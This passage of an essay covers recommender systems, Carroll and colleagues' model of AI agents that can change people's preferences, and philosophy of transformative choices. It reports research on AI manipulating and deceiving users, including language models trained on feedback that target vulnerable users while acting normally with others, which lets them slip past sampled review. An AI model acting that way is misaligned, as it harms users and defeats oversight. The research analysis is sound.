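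Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, compared newer personalisation with slightly older personalisation, so their result doesn't show how either compares with no personalisation. More titles also don't necessarily mean more variety. If Ruth's assistant found her three excellent thrillers she had never heard of, her count would rise by three, but she would learn nothing more about dramas. Viewers also became slightly more dependent on the recommender, as the share of first plays that came from its suggestions rose by 0.5%.

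Simulations can run for longer and compare many algorithms. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) repeatedly trains recommenders on choices they have already influenced. As simulated users relied more on recommendations, nearly all the algorithms led individuals to explore more widely but made the group's choices less varied, by as much as 28% in one case. The exception was the most accurate algorithm, which reduced the group's variety at first but returned it to roughly its original level when users relied on it completely. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a similar conflict among field studies: some found that individuals' choices broadened, while others found that listening became less varied over time.

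Averages may also hide the people most at risk. In another simulation, *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) found that users with narrow interests had more difficulty escaping a filter bubble through their own behaviour. A little randomness in the recommendations did not help. The measure of how easily users could escape was lowest when about 30% of recommendations were random. Rafieian and Zuo's simulated users benefited from spending the same proportion of their time without a recommender. The two results are compatible because being shown a random film is different from choosing one. But simulated users respond as their designers decide, so neither result can replace a trial in which a platform deliberately adds unfamiliar items.

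### Narrow habits and frozen tastes

If a study found that Ruth's viewing had narrowed since she got her assistant, that would not be evidence on its own that her tastes had stopped changing. She might have tried dramas, found she disliked them and given them up.

Her viewing could also narrow because her tastes have changed. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gives an example from a simulation in which language models play the users. One simulated user began with an interest in history. After watching a video about Soviet leaders, it skipped the next history video because it covered a different topic. Exposure had narrowed its interests rather than holding them in place. Conversely, someone could watch more titles every year while her ranking of thrillers and dramas stayed the same.

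The Spotify experiment provides some evidence on whether recommendations have lasting effects. During its two weeks, people with personalised recommendations also streamed 10.47% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, and those streams were slightly less varied. Holtz and colleagues took this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. But when they followed the same people until July, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases vanished, including differences in what people looked for on their own. Most of the drop in variety seems to have come from what the app showed people.

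Even this follow-up is hard to interpret, because Spotify removed the shelf for a while after the experiment and then, in late May, gave everyone the personalised version. The two groups might have become more alike partly because they were now seeing the same version. Two weeks is also a short time to form a taste, and all the subjects were new to podcasts on Spotify, so few can have had settled habits there for an algorithm to preserve.

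A better test of lock-in would start with people who have established tastes and know the alternatives well. Researchers would ask them to rank a set of films or music, then randomly assign them to use either a personalised agent or a menu that ignores their history for a year or more. Both groups would then rank the same set again, without recommendations. If the agent locks tastes in, its users' rankings should have changed less than the other group's. Because participants would already know the options well, discovering new ones wouldn't affect the result.

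The test would still not show which route was responsible. To find out, the researchers could add a third group that sees the same wide menu as the people without personalisation but can discuss it with an assistant that remembers their past choices. If this group's rankings also changed less, the cause would have to be something the assistant said, since the group had seen the whole menu.

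## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

A year-long trial could show whether an agent keeps its users' preferences from changing, but not whether it should serve a user's earlier or later preferences. A user may want different things at the end of the trial than at the start, and the agent may have contributed to the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it goes against one of her requests.

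The problem gets harder if the assistant can influence Alice. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. It would then ignore her first request and support her unhealthy eating. She would end up truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

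### From one reward function to several

Computer scientists often describe an agent's choices with a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a turns state s into state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

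An MDP has only one reward function, so the same film in the same circumstances always gets the same score. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It adds a set of cognitive states θ that the person can be in, each with its own reward function R_θ. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world.

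A cognitive state includes anything that affects how someone evaluates a step, such as her preferences, beliefs or mood. The model therefore doesn't separate preference change from preference discovery. Ruth moves to a new θ whether she comes to like dramas or finds out that she has always liked them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that hunger or a new belief should count as a real change in what someone wants, but they argue that software that learns reward functions from people's behaviour can't reliably filter out these effects.

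Each reward function scores every step, including steps at which the person is in some other cognitive state. Ruth can have a view today on what she should watch in five years, even if her tastes will have changed by then. If one policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have, the agent can follow it. Otherwise, the situation is normatively ambiguous.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

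In the main example, Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced, and in the influenced state he is a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which puts him in the natural state, whichever state he was in before. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
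|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

One compromise is to score each step by Bob's preferences at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob is still in his natural state when he sees it. Each later one scores 100. Over H steps, converting Bob scores −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving him alone scores 10H.

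| Steps | Convert Bob at once | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

An agent that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans over more than two steps. Some recommenders have nearly this objective. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward. The reward is the user's clicks or other engagement at each moment.

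Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes a person's cognitive states develop differently than they would if the agent did nothing. The definition covers side effects as well as deliberate persuasion, and it doesn't imply that the influence is bad.

The numbers are evidence that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if both versions of him score their experiences on the same scale, which von Weizsäcker refused to assume about people with changing tastes. Letting each Bob adjust his scores to get his way wouldn't help. If natural Bob said that the first conspiracy theory took 10,000 points off his total, conversion would still give a higher total over 113 steps or more. He could raise the figure again, but influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response.

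Real-time reward can even lead an agent to do what no version of the person wants. In another example, a person originally gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. Once influenced, she gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction by 5 points, but the agent influences her because the influenced version gives both options higher scores.

### Serving the preferences a person starts with

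A designer could instead score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts in his natural state, the agent never shows him a conspiracy theory. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learned his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one. If he recovers by chance, the agent will convert him again. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a Bob who is still a conspiracy theorist will ask for more conspiracy theories. This lock-in follows from the objective, even when the agent has enough data.

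A version of the cooking game Overcooked shows how this kind of lock-in could lead a robot to interfere with what a person does. The two make soup together, and the person initially cares only about the score and delivering plates. Each onion she puts in a pot moves her halfway towards caring only about the score and onions. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from adding an onion, even if the onion would help the score, because she might then want to deliver fewer plates.

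With real-time reward, the robot has the opposite incentive. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes delivering onions has more to enjoy than someone who likes delivering plates. The robot could block the plates until she gives up and starts delivering onions.

Helping a person act on their initial preferences can also make them lose those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet but isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to, but if he became a poet, he would hate it.

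Judged by the preferences Derek starts with, the assistant should get him to write poetry and keep him writing. He then scores his life at −10 points per step, while the assistant keeps encouraging him to pursue an ambition he no longer has. Other versions of the example could make the later Derek unhappier by any amount without changing the assistant's best policy. Because the objective leaves out his later preferences, the assistant has no reason to change them for their own sake, but it also has no reason to avoid changing them as a side effect.

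### How far ahead the agent plans

With a horizon of one or two steps, the agent leaves natural Bob alone. Some researchers have therefore suggested keeping agents short-sighted, while others have found that short-sighted agents can also have influence incentives. Carroll and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the several effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since teaching someone a difficult idea or wearing down an opinion may take many steps. It gives the agent more time to benefit from its influence, as with Bob. But it also makes the agent account for later downsides.

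Clickbait is an example of the last effect. Suppose a reader gets 5 points from a sound news story and 8 from a misleading headline, but on the day after a misleading headline she trusts the site less and gets only 1 point from whatever it shows her. An agent that plans one day ahead picks the headline, but one that plans two days ahead starts with the news story, because two news stories would give it 10 points and starting with the headline would give it at most 9. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

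Maximizing real-time reward over a long horizon creates its own problem, because the best policy may be to change the person. A theorem establishes this for a person with two possible cognitive states, where the change from the first to the second is permanent and every action's outcome is certain. If the agent could satisfy her more per step after the change, on average over the long run, than it ever could without it, then every best policy changes her when the horizon is long enough.

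The proof works because the cost of changing someone comes once, while the gain comes again at every later step. Suppose Ruth gets 7 points an evening from films, and her assistant could turn her into someone who gets 7.1 points an evening from quiz shows. If the change costs her 50 points in dull evenings along the way, it pays for itself after 500 more. Neither the size of the one-off cost nor what Ruth thinks of quiz shows now can prevent this. They can only put it off. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers when the system stops, but the same reasoning explains why he gets converted.)

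There may be no safe intermediate horizon. Carroll and colleagues constructed an example in which influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, not worthwhile with two to five, the best policy with six to 15, and not worthwhile again from 16 onwards. Different kinds of influence also become worthwhile at different horizons. A video site that lengthened its recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait might give it enough time to learn how to addict viewers.

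It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos by the predicted length of the whole viewing session. Such a system picks only the next video, but its prediction depends on everything that follows, including its own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces, it should eventually behave like a system that plans the whole session. This assumes its predictions are accurate and viewers' habits stay much the same.

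### Eight objectives compared

Since changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which of a person's preferences they count.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong | Is desirable change allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | Yes, if it makes her more satisfied later |
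| Final reward | The person's at the end | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, even with a horizon of one step | Yes, but so is any harmful change she ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, and Derek becomes an unhappy poet | Only if it serves what she wanted at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the agent | Derek still becomes an unhappy poet | Yes, if it would have happened anyway, but the agent doesn't aim to improve on it |
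| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the agent may not alter how they develop | The agent can often do little or nothing | Only if it would have happened anyway |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the present step, with no thought for later ones | Clickbait, and an already converted Bob stays converted | Only if it pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person, which the designer picks | The designer may pick badly, and Derek's case can still arise | Yes, if that version favours it |
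| ParetoUD | Those of every version she could become | Often only inaction is acceptable | Only if no version loses by it |

Final reward, which judges an experience by the person's preferences at the end, is attractive because people often understand an experience better once it is over. But an agent with this objective can do anything to a person as long as she approves afterwards. In Derek's case, its best policy is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop, so that he regains his old ambition and approves of his life as a poet.

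The usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people rate a response after reading it. A response can therefore earn a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked only a small sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

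Natural shifts reward avoids some lock-in. If Ruth would have outgrown thrillers without the agent, her later scores reflect that. Natural shifts reward doesn't help Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet if the assistant had left him alone. Constrained real-time reward helps him by forbidding the assistant to change his preferences, but in most of the examples it allows only inaction.

Both objectives depend on a baseline of inaction, and it isn't always clear what counts as inaction. An assistant can stay silent, but a news site has to put something on its front page. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the baseline instead, an agent that wasn't allowed to influence readers' preferences would have to leave readers disillusioned, as clickbait does.

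Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right version of the person. One candidate, which goes back to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is who she would be if she knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put her in that state and ask what she wants. A designer could instead give weight to several versions, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes, but would then have to choose the weights.

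### When every version of a person has to agree

ParetoUD, short for Pareto and unambiguous desirability, tries to avoid picking a favourite. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ the person could reach

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored by the version of the person in state θ. The agent looks for a policy that meets this condition and is Pareto efficient, meaning no other acceptable policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the rest.

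This rule protects Bob because natural Bob values each step of conspiracy theories at −100 and each step of inaction at 10, so he loses 110 points per step. That loss rules the policy out, however much influenced Bob would gain. Natural Bob's preferences still block conspiracy theories after he has become a conspiracy theorist, which leaves only inaction. More generally, the more a person could change, the more versions of her there are, and any one of them can rule out a policy.

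The rule also blocks changes that many people would welcome. Every classical concert would leave Ruth worse off by her initial tastes, so an agent that followed ParetoUD would never take her to one, however much she would come to enjoy them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the rule permits no useful action, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

Sometimes the rule does allow the assistant to act. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. Inaction is therefore Pareto inefficient, and the assistant may encourage either career. But the rule doesn't determine which one, so an assistant could satisfy it by steering Taylor towards the career that suited the assistant's owner.

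The rule can also count a harmful habit as desirable. In the betting example, Ruth prefers an evening with the app to one without it at every stage of the habit. If each stage is a separate cognitive state, betting every evening is unambiguously desirable and the case is not normatively ambiguous, even though the habit leaves her worse off. By contrast, an agent that maximised real-time reward over a long horizon would keep her away from the app almost entirely.

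The unanimity is misleading because it covers only what Pollak called conditional preferences. A reward function in a DR-MDP can't directly represent a meta-preference, such as not wanting to become a gambler. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future models should let people evaluate the changes themselves.

### The same numbers in a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and inaction 10. When energised, she rates a nudge 100 and inaction −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would rather it didn't.

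Diana's example has the same numbers and mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob. No formula that uses only the structure and the numbers can give both answers. With real-time or final reward and a horizon of at least three steps, the agent nudges Diana and converts Bob. With ParetoUD, it leaves both alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that nudging Diana is debatable, since she may have a right to be left on the couch.

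A designer who knows both stories can favour natural Bob in one and energised Diana in the other. This is much harder for the designer of a social media recommender, which may affect a user's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once. Any recommendation could influence the user, and the designer can't write a separate rule for every possible change.

One objection is that the examples leave too much out. If exercise improves Diana's health and conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, a complete description would include these facts, and the numbers in the two examples would no longer match. Carroll and colleagues agree that the descriptions are incomplete, but doubt that anyone could get people to express every morally relevant fact as scores. They also prove that one can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP with a single reward function, if necessary by including the whole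 history in each state, but only after someone has chosen an objective.

They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a general theory of how to do it. Agents might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises even if no policy is best in every respect.

### Replies and new evidence

Kanwal and Tran accept most of this analysis but consider ParetoUD too conservative, since it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. (Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is slightly too strong. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but it isn't Pareto efficient in Taylor's case.) They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they want to govern it.

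Kanwal and Tran's model tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates the agent's actions from the design of the interface, which people choose. If a recommender's users changed, this second separation would help show whether the cause was what the software picked or how the company chose to display it. The agent tries to improve the person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change her, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences.

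One of these limits is on inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran divide a person's preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, and measure how far these layers favour different actions. The agent must keep the total conflict over time within a set tolerance. This could help distinguish Diana from Bob if exercise brings her wants closer to her goals, while conspiracy theories set him against commitments he still has. But if Bob had changed completely, he might have no inner conflict left.

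Another limit is that the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end. This has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob would be delighted after being influenced. Kanwal and Tran therefore have to rely heavily on their other limits, including bounds on manipulation. They offer the model as a sketch and leave open how to measure inner conflict and how much of it to tolerate.

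Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every reward function and how its actions would change the person. In practice, it can be hard to tell even whether someone has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session.

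On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some comparisons were repeated within a single session, so not all of these reversals can reflect a change of view over several days. But there was also some sign of gradual change, because when Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less.

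This instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on a single person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In three of four tests, the error rate for the least stable group also rose as time passed after training.

Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an agent should follow their later answers. Or they may have become tired, in which case their earlier answers were better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even a long record of choices can't show which explanation is right, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

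## Choosing experiences that will change what one wants

Keswani and colleagues would ask people for their reasons, but someone about to make a life-changing choice may have no good reasons to give. Suppose Ruth is considering spending a year learning to love opera, which bores her. She is also wondering whether to have a child, and a friend wants her to take up betting. Any of these could change what she wants, and she can't be sure beforehand how she would feel about the result. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can make such choices rationally, and therefore about whether Ruth could reasonably ask for help coming to want something new.

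### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has it. It is personally transformative if it also changes her deeply, for example by replacing her core preferences. For most people, having a first child does both. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good and how likely each outcome is, and takes the option with the highest expected value. Rough estimates are good enough.
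2. People usually decide whether to have a child by considering what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what having a child of her own is like before she has one.
4. Without knowing what it is like, she can't put even a rough value on it.

So she can't rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, based on what she thinks having a child would be like. Both choices would require the same comparison.

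The third premise draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that until then, Mary can't know whether red will delight or terrify her, and could guess correctly only by luck.

Changing preferences create a further problem that none of the four premises covers. Even if Ruth could foresee her life as a parent in detail, she would be judging it by the values of someone without children. Having the child might change her values so that the same life looked much better or worse to her.

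Decision rules that work without probabilities don't help. One such rule, maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which still requires knowing how bad each outcome would be. Paul's example is Vegemite, the Australian spread. Someone who has never tried it can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes without knowing how intense either would be.

Ruth could settle the matter with statistics, but only by ignoring her own feelings. Paul cites survey research in which no group of parents reported greater emotional well-being than people without children, though she accepts that the overall evidence is mixed. Someone who relied on these figures alone would stay childless even if she had always longed for a child. If the figures had favored parenthood, she would have a child even if she had always dreaded it. Paul finds both decisions bizarre.

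The argument is weaker for opera and betting, because Ruth can try an evening of either without risking much. Paul even accepts that people can shape themselves by choosing reflectively what music to listen to. But one evening won't teach Ruth what it is like to love opera or to be unable to stop betting. She does know that she could lose her savings by betting, which may be reason enough to refuse, whatever the experience is like.

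### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own suggestion, in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), is that people instead choose whether to discover what the experience is like and how it would change them. Ruth would ask whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she would become. She can answer that now because it depends on a preference she already has.

Choosing an experience for the value of discovery suits opera well, since curiosity is a good reason to buy a ticket. It suits parenthood less well because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out, a parent who chose on this basis would be leaving out any concern for the child. The entry also reports the philosopher Agnes Callard's objection that Paul gives people no way to value one discovery above another. For example, Ruth would learn a great deal about herself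 by becoming a gambler. If she would rather not learn it, her reason must come from something other than the value of discovery.

### Relying on other people's reports

Several philosophers reply that Ruth can learn enough from other people. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that if this experience was close enough to parenthood, the transformation had already happened. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could build gradually from the experience of babysitting to imagining parenthood. That is harder to believe of someone with no comparable experience, such as a person deaf from birth trying to imagine hearing.

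Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa give a stronger reply, in which they accept Paul's claim about what people can know. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a positive experience that nobody can describe. Looking inside is surely rational, and if so, the fourth premise is false, because a person can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like.

Paul responds that someone who looks in the box isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. She also thinks that an authentic choice about something as personal as parenthood requires people to assign the values themselves. These replies preserve her conclusion as worded but change the objection. People who rely on others may be choosing rationally, and their fault, if they have one, is that the choice isn't fully their own.

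The box example also stipulates that the experience is good, whereas most testimony is harder to trust. In Paul's précis, Dracula invites a person to become a vampire, and his minions and a friend who has already accepted all recommend it. The bite may have changed what they want, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that a human would gain by joining them. Gamblers' testimony can be unreliable for the same reason. In the earlier betting example, Ruth would prefer an evening with the app at every stage of the habit, even as it made her worse off. She would learn more from people who had given up betting and could compare life with and without it.

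Ruth would also need to know whether she resembles the people she asks. Sarah Moss makes this point about probabilities, and the encyclopedia illustrates it with invented figures. Suppose half of all mothers find childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is a half.

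### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Even if Ruth knew exactly how her values would change, she would have to decide which values to go by. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes counting all of them. Richard Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, and he suggests treating a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Each option gets the weighted average

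value = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where each u is the value that one self places on the life the option leads to, and the weights α add up to 1.

His main example is Aneri, who has offers to join the police and to become a conservation officer. She now gives the police job 3 points and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police, she will come to care more about conformity and will give that job 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. If her present self has a weight of α, her future self has a weight of 1 − α, and her past selves are left out, the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job is worth 5.

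| Weight on Aneri's present self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 5 | Conservation |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 5 | Police |

The jobs and Aneri's values are the same in every row, so the weights alone decide the result.

Pettigrew treats uncertainty about future values like any other uncertainty, which is also his answer to Paul. Suppose Aneri gives her present and future selves equal weight, and police work has probability p of changing her values as described. If her values don't change, the job is still worth 3 points, so its expected value is 3 + 3.5p, and she should take it if p is above about 57%. She could estimate p from what happened to other recruits. A prospective parent could do the same with other parents, though Moss's worry about whether she resembles them would still apply.

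If opera develops like the concerts in the earlier example, it is worth 2 points to Ruth now and 7 later, against 5 for popular music. She should take it up if the weight on her present self is below 0.4, the same threshold that Bernheim and colleagues' formula gave for concerts. Now suppose she gives a betting habit 6 points, judging by its first evening, but will get only 3.5 from it later, while a life without it is worth 5 throughout. Betting then scores higher only if the weight on her present self is above 0.6.

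The formula could give a bad result if Ruth disliked the idea of betting but would become a contented gambler. Her scores for betting might then be 2 now and 7 later, the same as for opera, so any weights that sent her to the opera would also send her to the betting app.

### What the weights rest on

The formula requires a common scale for different selves, which von Weizsäcker thought impossible. Pettigrew rejects a scale that gives every self's worst imaginable outcome 0 and its best 1, because a man who imagined ever worse nightmares would thereby raise the score of a lemon ice cream. He offers another way of matching the scales, but Paul doubts that people can make such comparisons. She also objects that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

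Choosing the weights is harder. Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on them, but he discusses some considerations that might guide a person. People may reasonably give more weight to selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values. They may also consider what their past selves sacrificed. Blandine, for example, spent years practising to become a musician but has just lost interest in music and turned to physics. Her place at university depends partly on work her past selves did for music, and Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give their wishes some weight. On this view, the abandoned ambition in Derek's case could still matter.

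*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) argues that the considerations Pettigrew lists offer limited guidance. Fernando can make a binding decision to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to selves closer to his present one favours charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buy the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew could add moral quality to his list, but then the list would determine the choice and his formula would only record it. Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

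Weighting by closeness also favours staying the same. The more an experience would change Ruth, the less her later self would resemble her present self, and the less that later self's satisfaction would count. This would discount parenthood more than opera, since parenthood may change her more.

### Callard's aspiration

Paul and Pettigrew both picture a person making a choice at a single moment. Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) describes a slower process, aspiration, in which a person works to acquire a value that she can so far see only dimly. Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory* gives the example of someone who resolves to appreciate classical music after having had little interest in it, and must therefore value an activity that she doesn't yet know how to value.

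Ruth would be in this position with opera. It bores her now, so she can't go for pleasure, and she doesn't yet understand the pleasure it gives people who love it. Callard's solution is a proleptic reason, a provisional reason to pursue something the person only partly grasps. Ruth might start going because she sees a friend's face change during an aria and wants to know what he hears. She expects to replace this reason with a better one as she learns. If she went only to impress her boss, she would already fully understand her reason and would not be aspiring to anything in opera.

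Callard thinks that parenthood usually happens this way too. In *Aspiration*, a review of the book, Thomason explains that prospective parents fantasise about parenthood, try to learn about it and watch children while thinking about having their own. Their decision to go ahead is part of a longer process, which can stop and restart. This describes many parents more realistically than the leap in Paul's argument. But a person can prepare for years and still be surprised by the child, and unlike an opera lover, she can't stop after a few months.

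Many people become gamblers without aspiring to it. They bet for the excitement, which they already understand, and the habit grows. But someone could aspire to become a skilled poker player and find after years of effort that the life wasn't worth having. Callard's account can explain how that person acted for reasons throughout, but their limited understanding of the goal also kept them from seeing its faults.

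### Frankfurt's desires about desires

Ruth might also want to be rid of a desire. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Gintis's meta-preferences are much the same thing. Frankfurt also distinguished second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains this distinction with his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She might want to feel a craving in order to understand her patients, without wanting it to lead her to take the drug.

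An unwilling addict craves the drug and takes it, but his second-order volition is for some other desire to determine what he does. According to course notes from Pomona College, his will isn't free in Frankfurt's sense because it is not the will he wants. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may crave two things at once, but does not care which craving prevails.

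An unwilling gambler and a wanton have different attitudes but could place identical bets, so their betting records would not distinguish them. Ruth's case with opera is the reverse of the unwilling gambler's, because she lacks a desire that she wants to have and act on. With parenthood, she might resemble the psychologist and want to feel the longing her friends describe without wanting to have a child.

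Frankfurt's theory is about freedom, and a free will can still be foolish. A gambler who wholeheartedly approves of his betting, for example, has the will he wants. Pettigrew therefore refuses to let higher-order desires overrule all others. His example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. Pettigrew counts both this wish and Giang's present view that joking is a waste of time.

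### Whether Ruth can ask for help

Giang's friend Gail has the balance he wants, and he expects his values to drift towards hers if he spends more time with her. Ruth could similarly ask a friend, a teacher or her assistant to help her learn to love opera. The four accounts explain different parts of that request.

In Paul's view, Ruth can reasonably ask for help in discovering something, including advice and evidence about how others fared. She can't reasonably expect anyone to tell her what it will be like for her, and she shouldn't let others make the decision. An assistant with records of a million new opera-goers could improve her odds without removing either of these limits.

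Under Pettigrew's rule, Ruth's request is reasonable if the weighted average favours the change. Whoever helps her needs to know her weights as well as a forecast of her tastes. A helper who supplied the weights would in effect be choosing for her, as the table for Aneri shows.

Callard supports asking for help most strongly. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, she calls aspirants "characteristically needy people" because they can see that their own grasp of value falls short. Ruth can't specify exactly what she wants to learn or fully judge her progress, so she needs someone who understands opera better than she does. She therefore has to trust her helper more than someone ordering a pizza has to trust the cook.

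Frankfurt's distinction between wanting to have a desire and wanting that desire to move one to act clarifies what Ruth is asking for. If an assistant made her long for opera but she still stayed home every night, she would have the desire but not the will she wanted. The distinction also helps explain why people ask for help against a desire, as when an unwilling gambler asks a friend to keep his bank card.

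The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests approaching large decisions in small, reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Ruth could ask for this kind of help with opera, starting with one act and a good explanation. She can't try having a child in this way, though looking after a friend's baby for a week may teach her something. Small steps are dangerous with betting because each one can seem acceptable, as it did to Pollak's smoker, who reached three packs a day. The help Ruth needs with betting may be a firm refusal that she has arranged in advance.

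Her helper would then have to know what to do if she changed her mind. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill has kept his atheist values and that fear is tempting him to act against them. Brenda, also an atheist, finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest. Her values have changed. If Ruth asks her assistant to unblock the betting app, she may be in Bill's position or in Brenda's, and she could use the same words in either case.

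## What exploration costs and who pays for it

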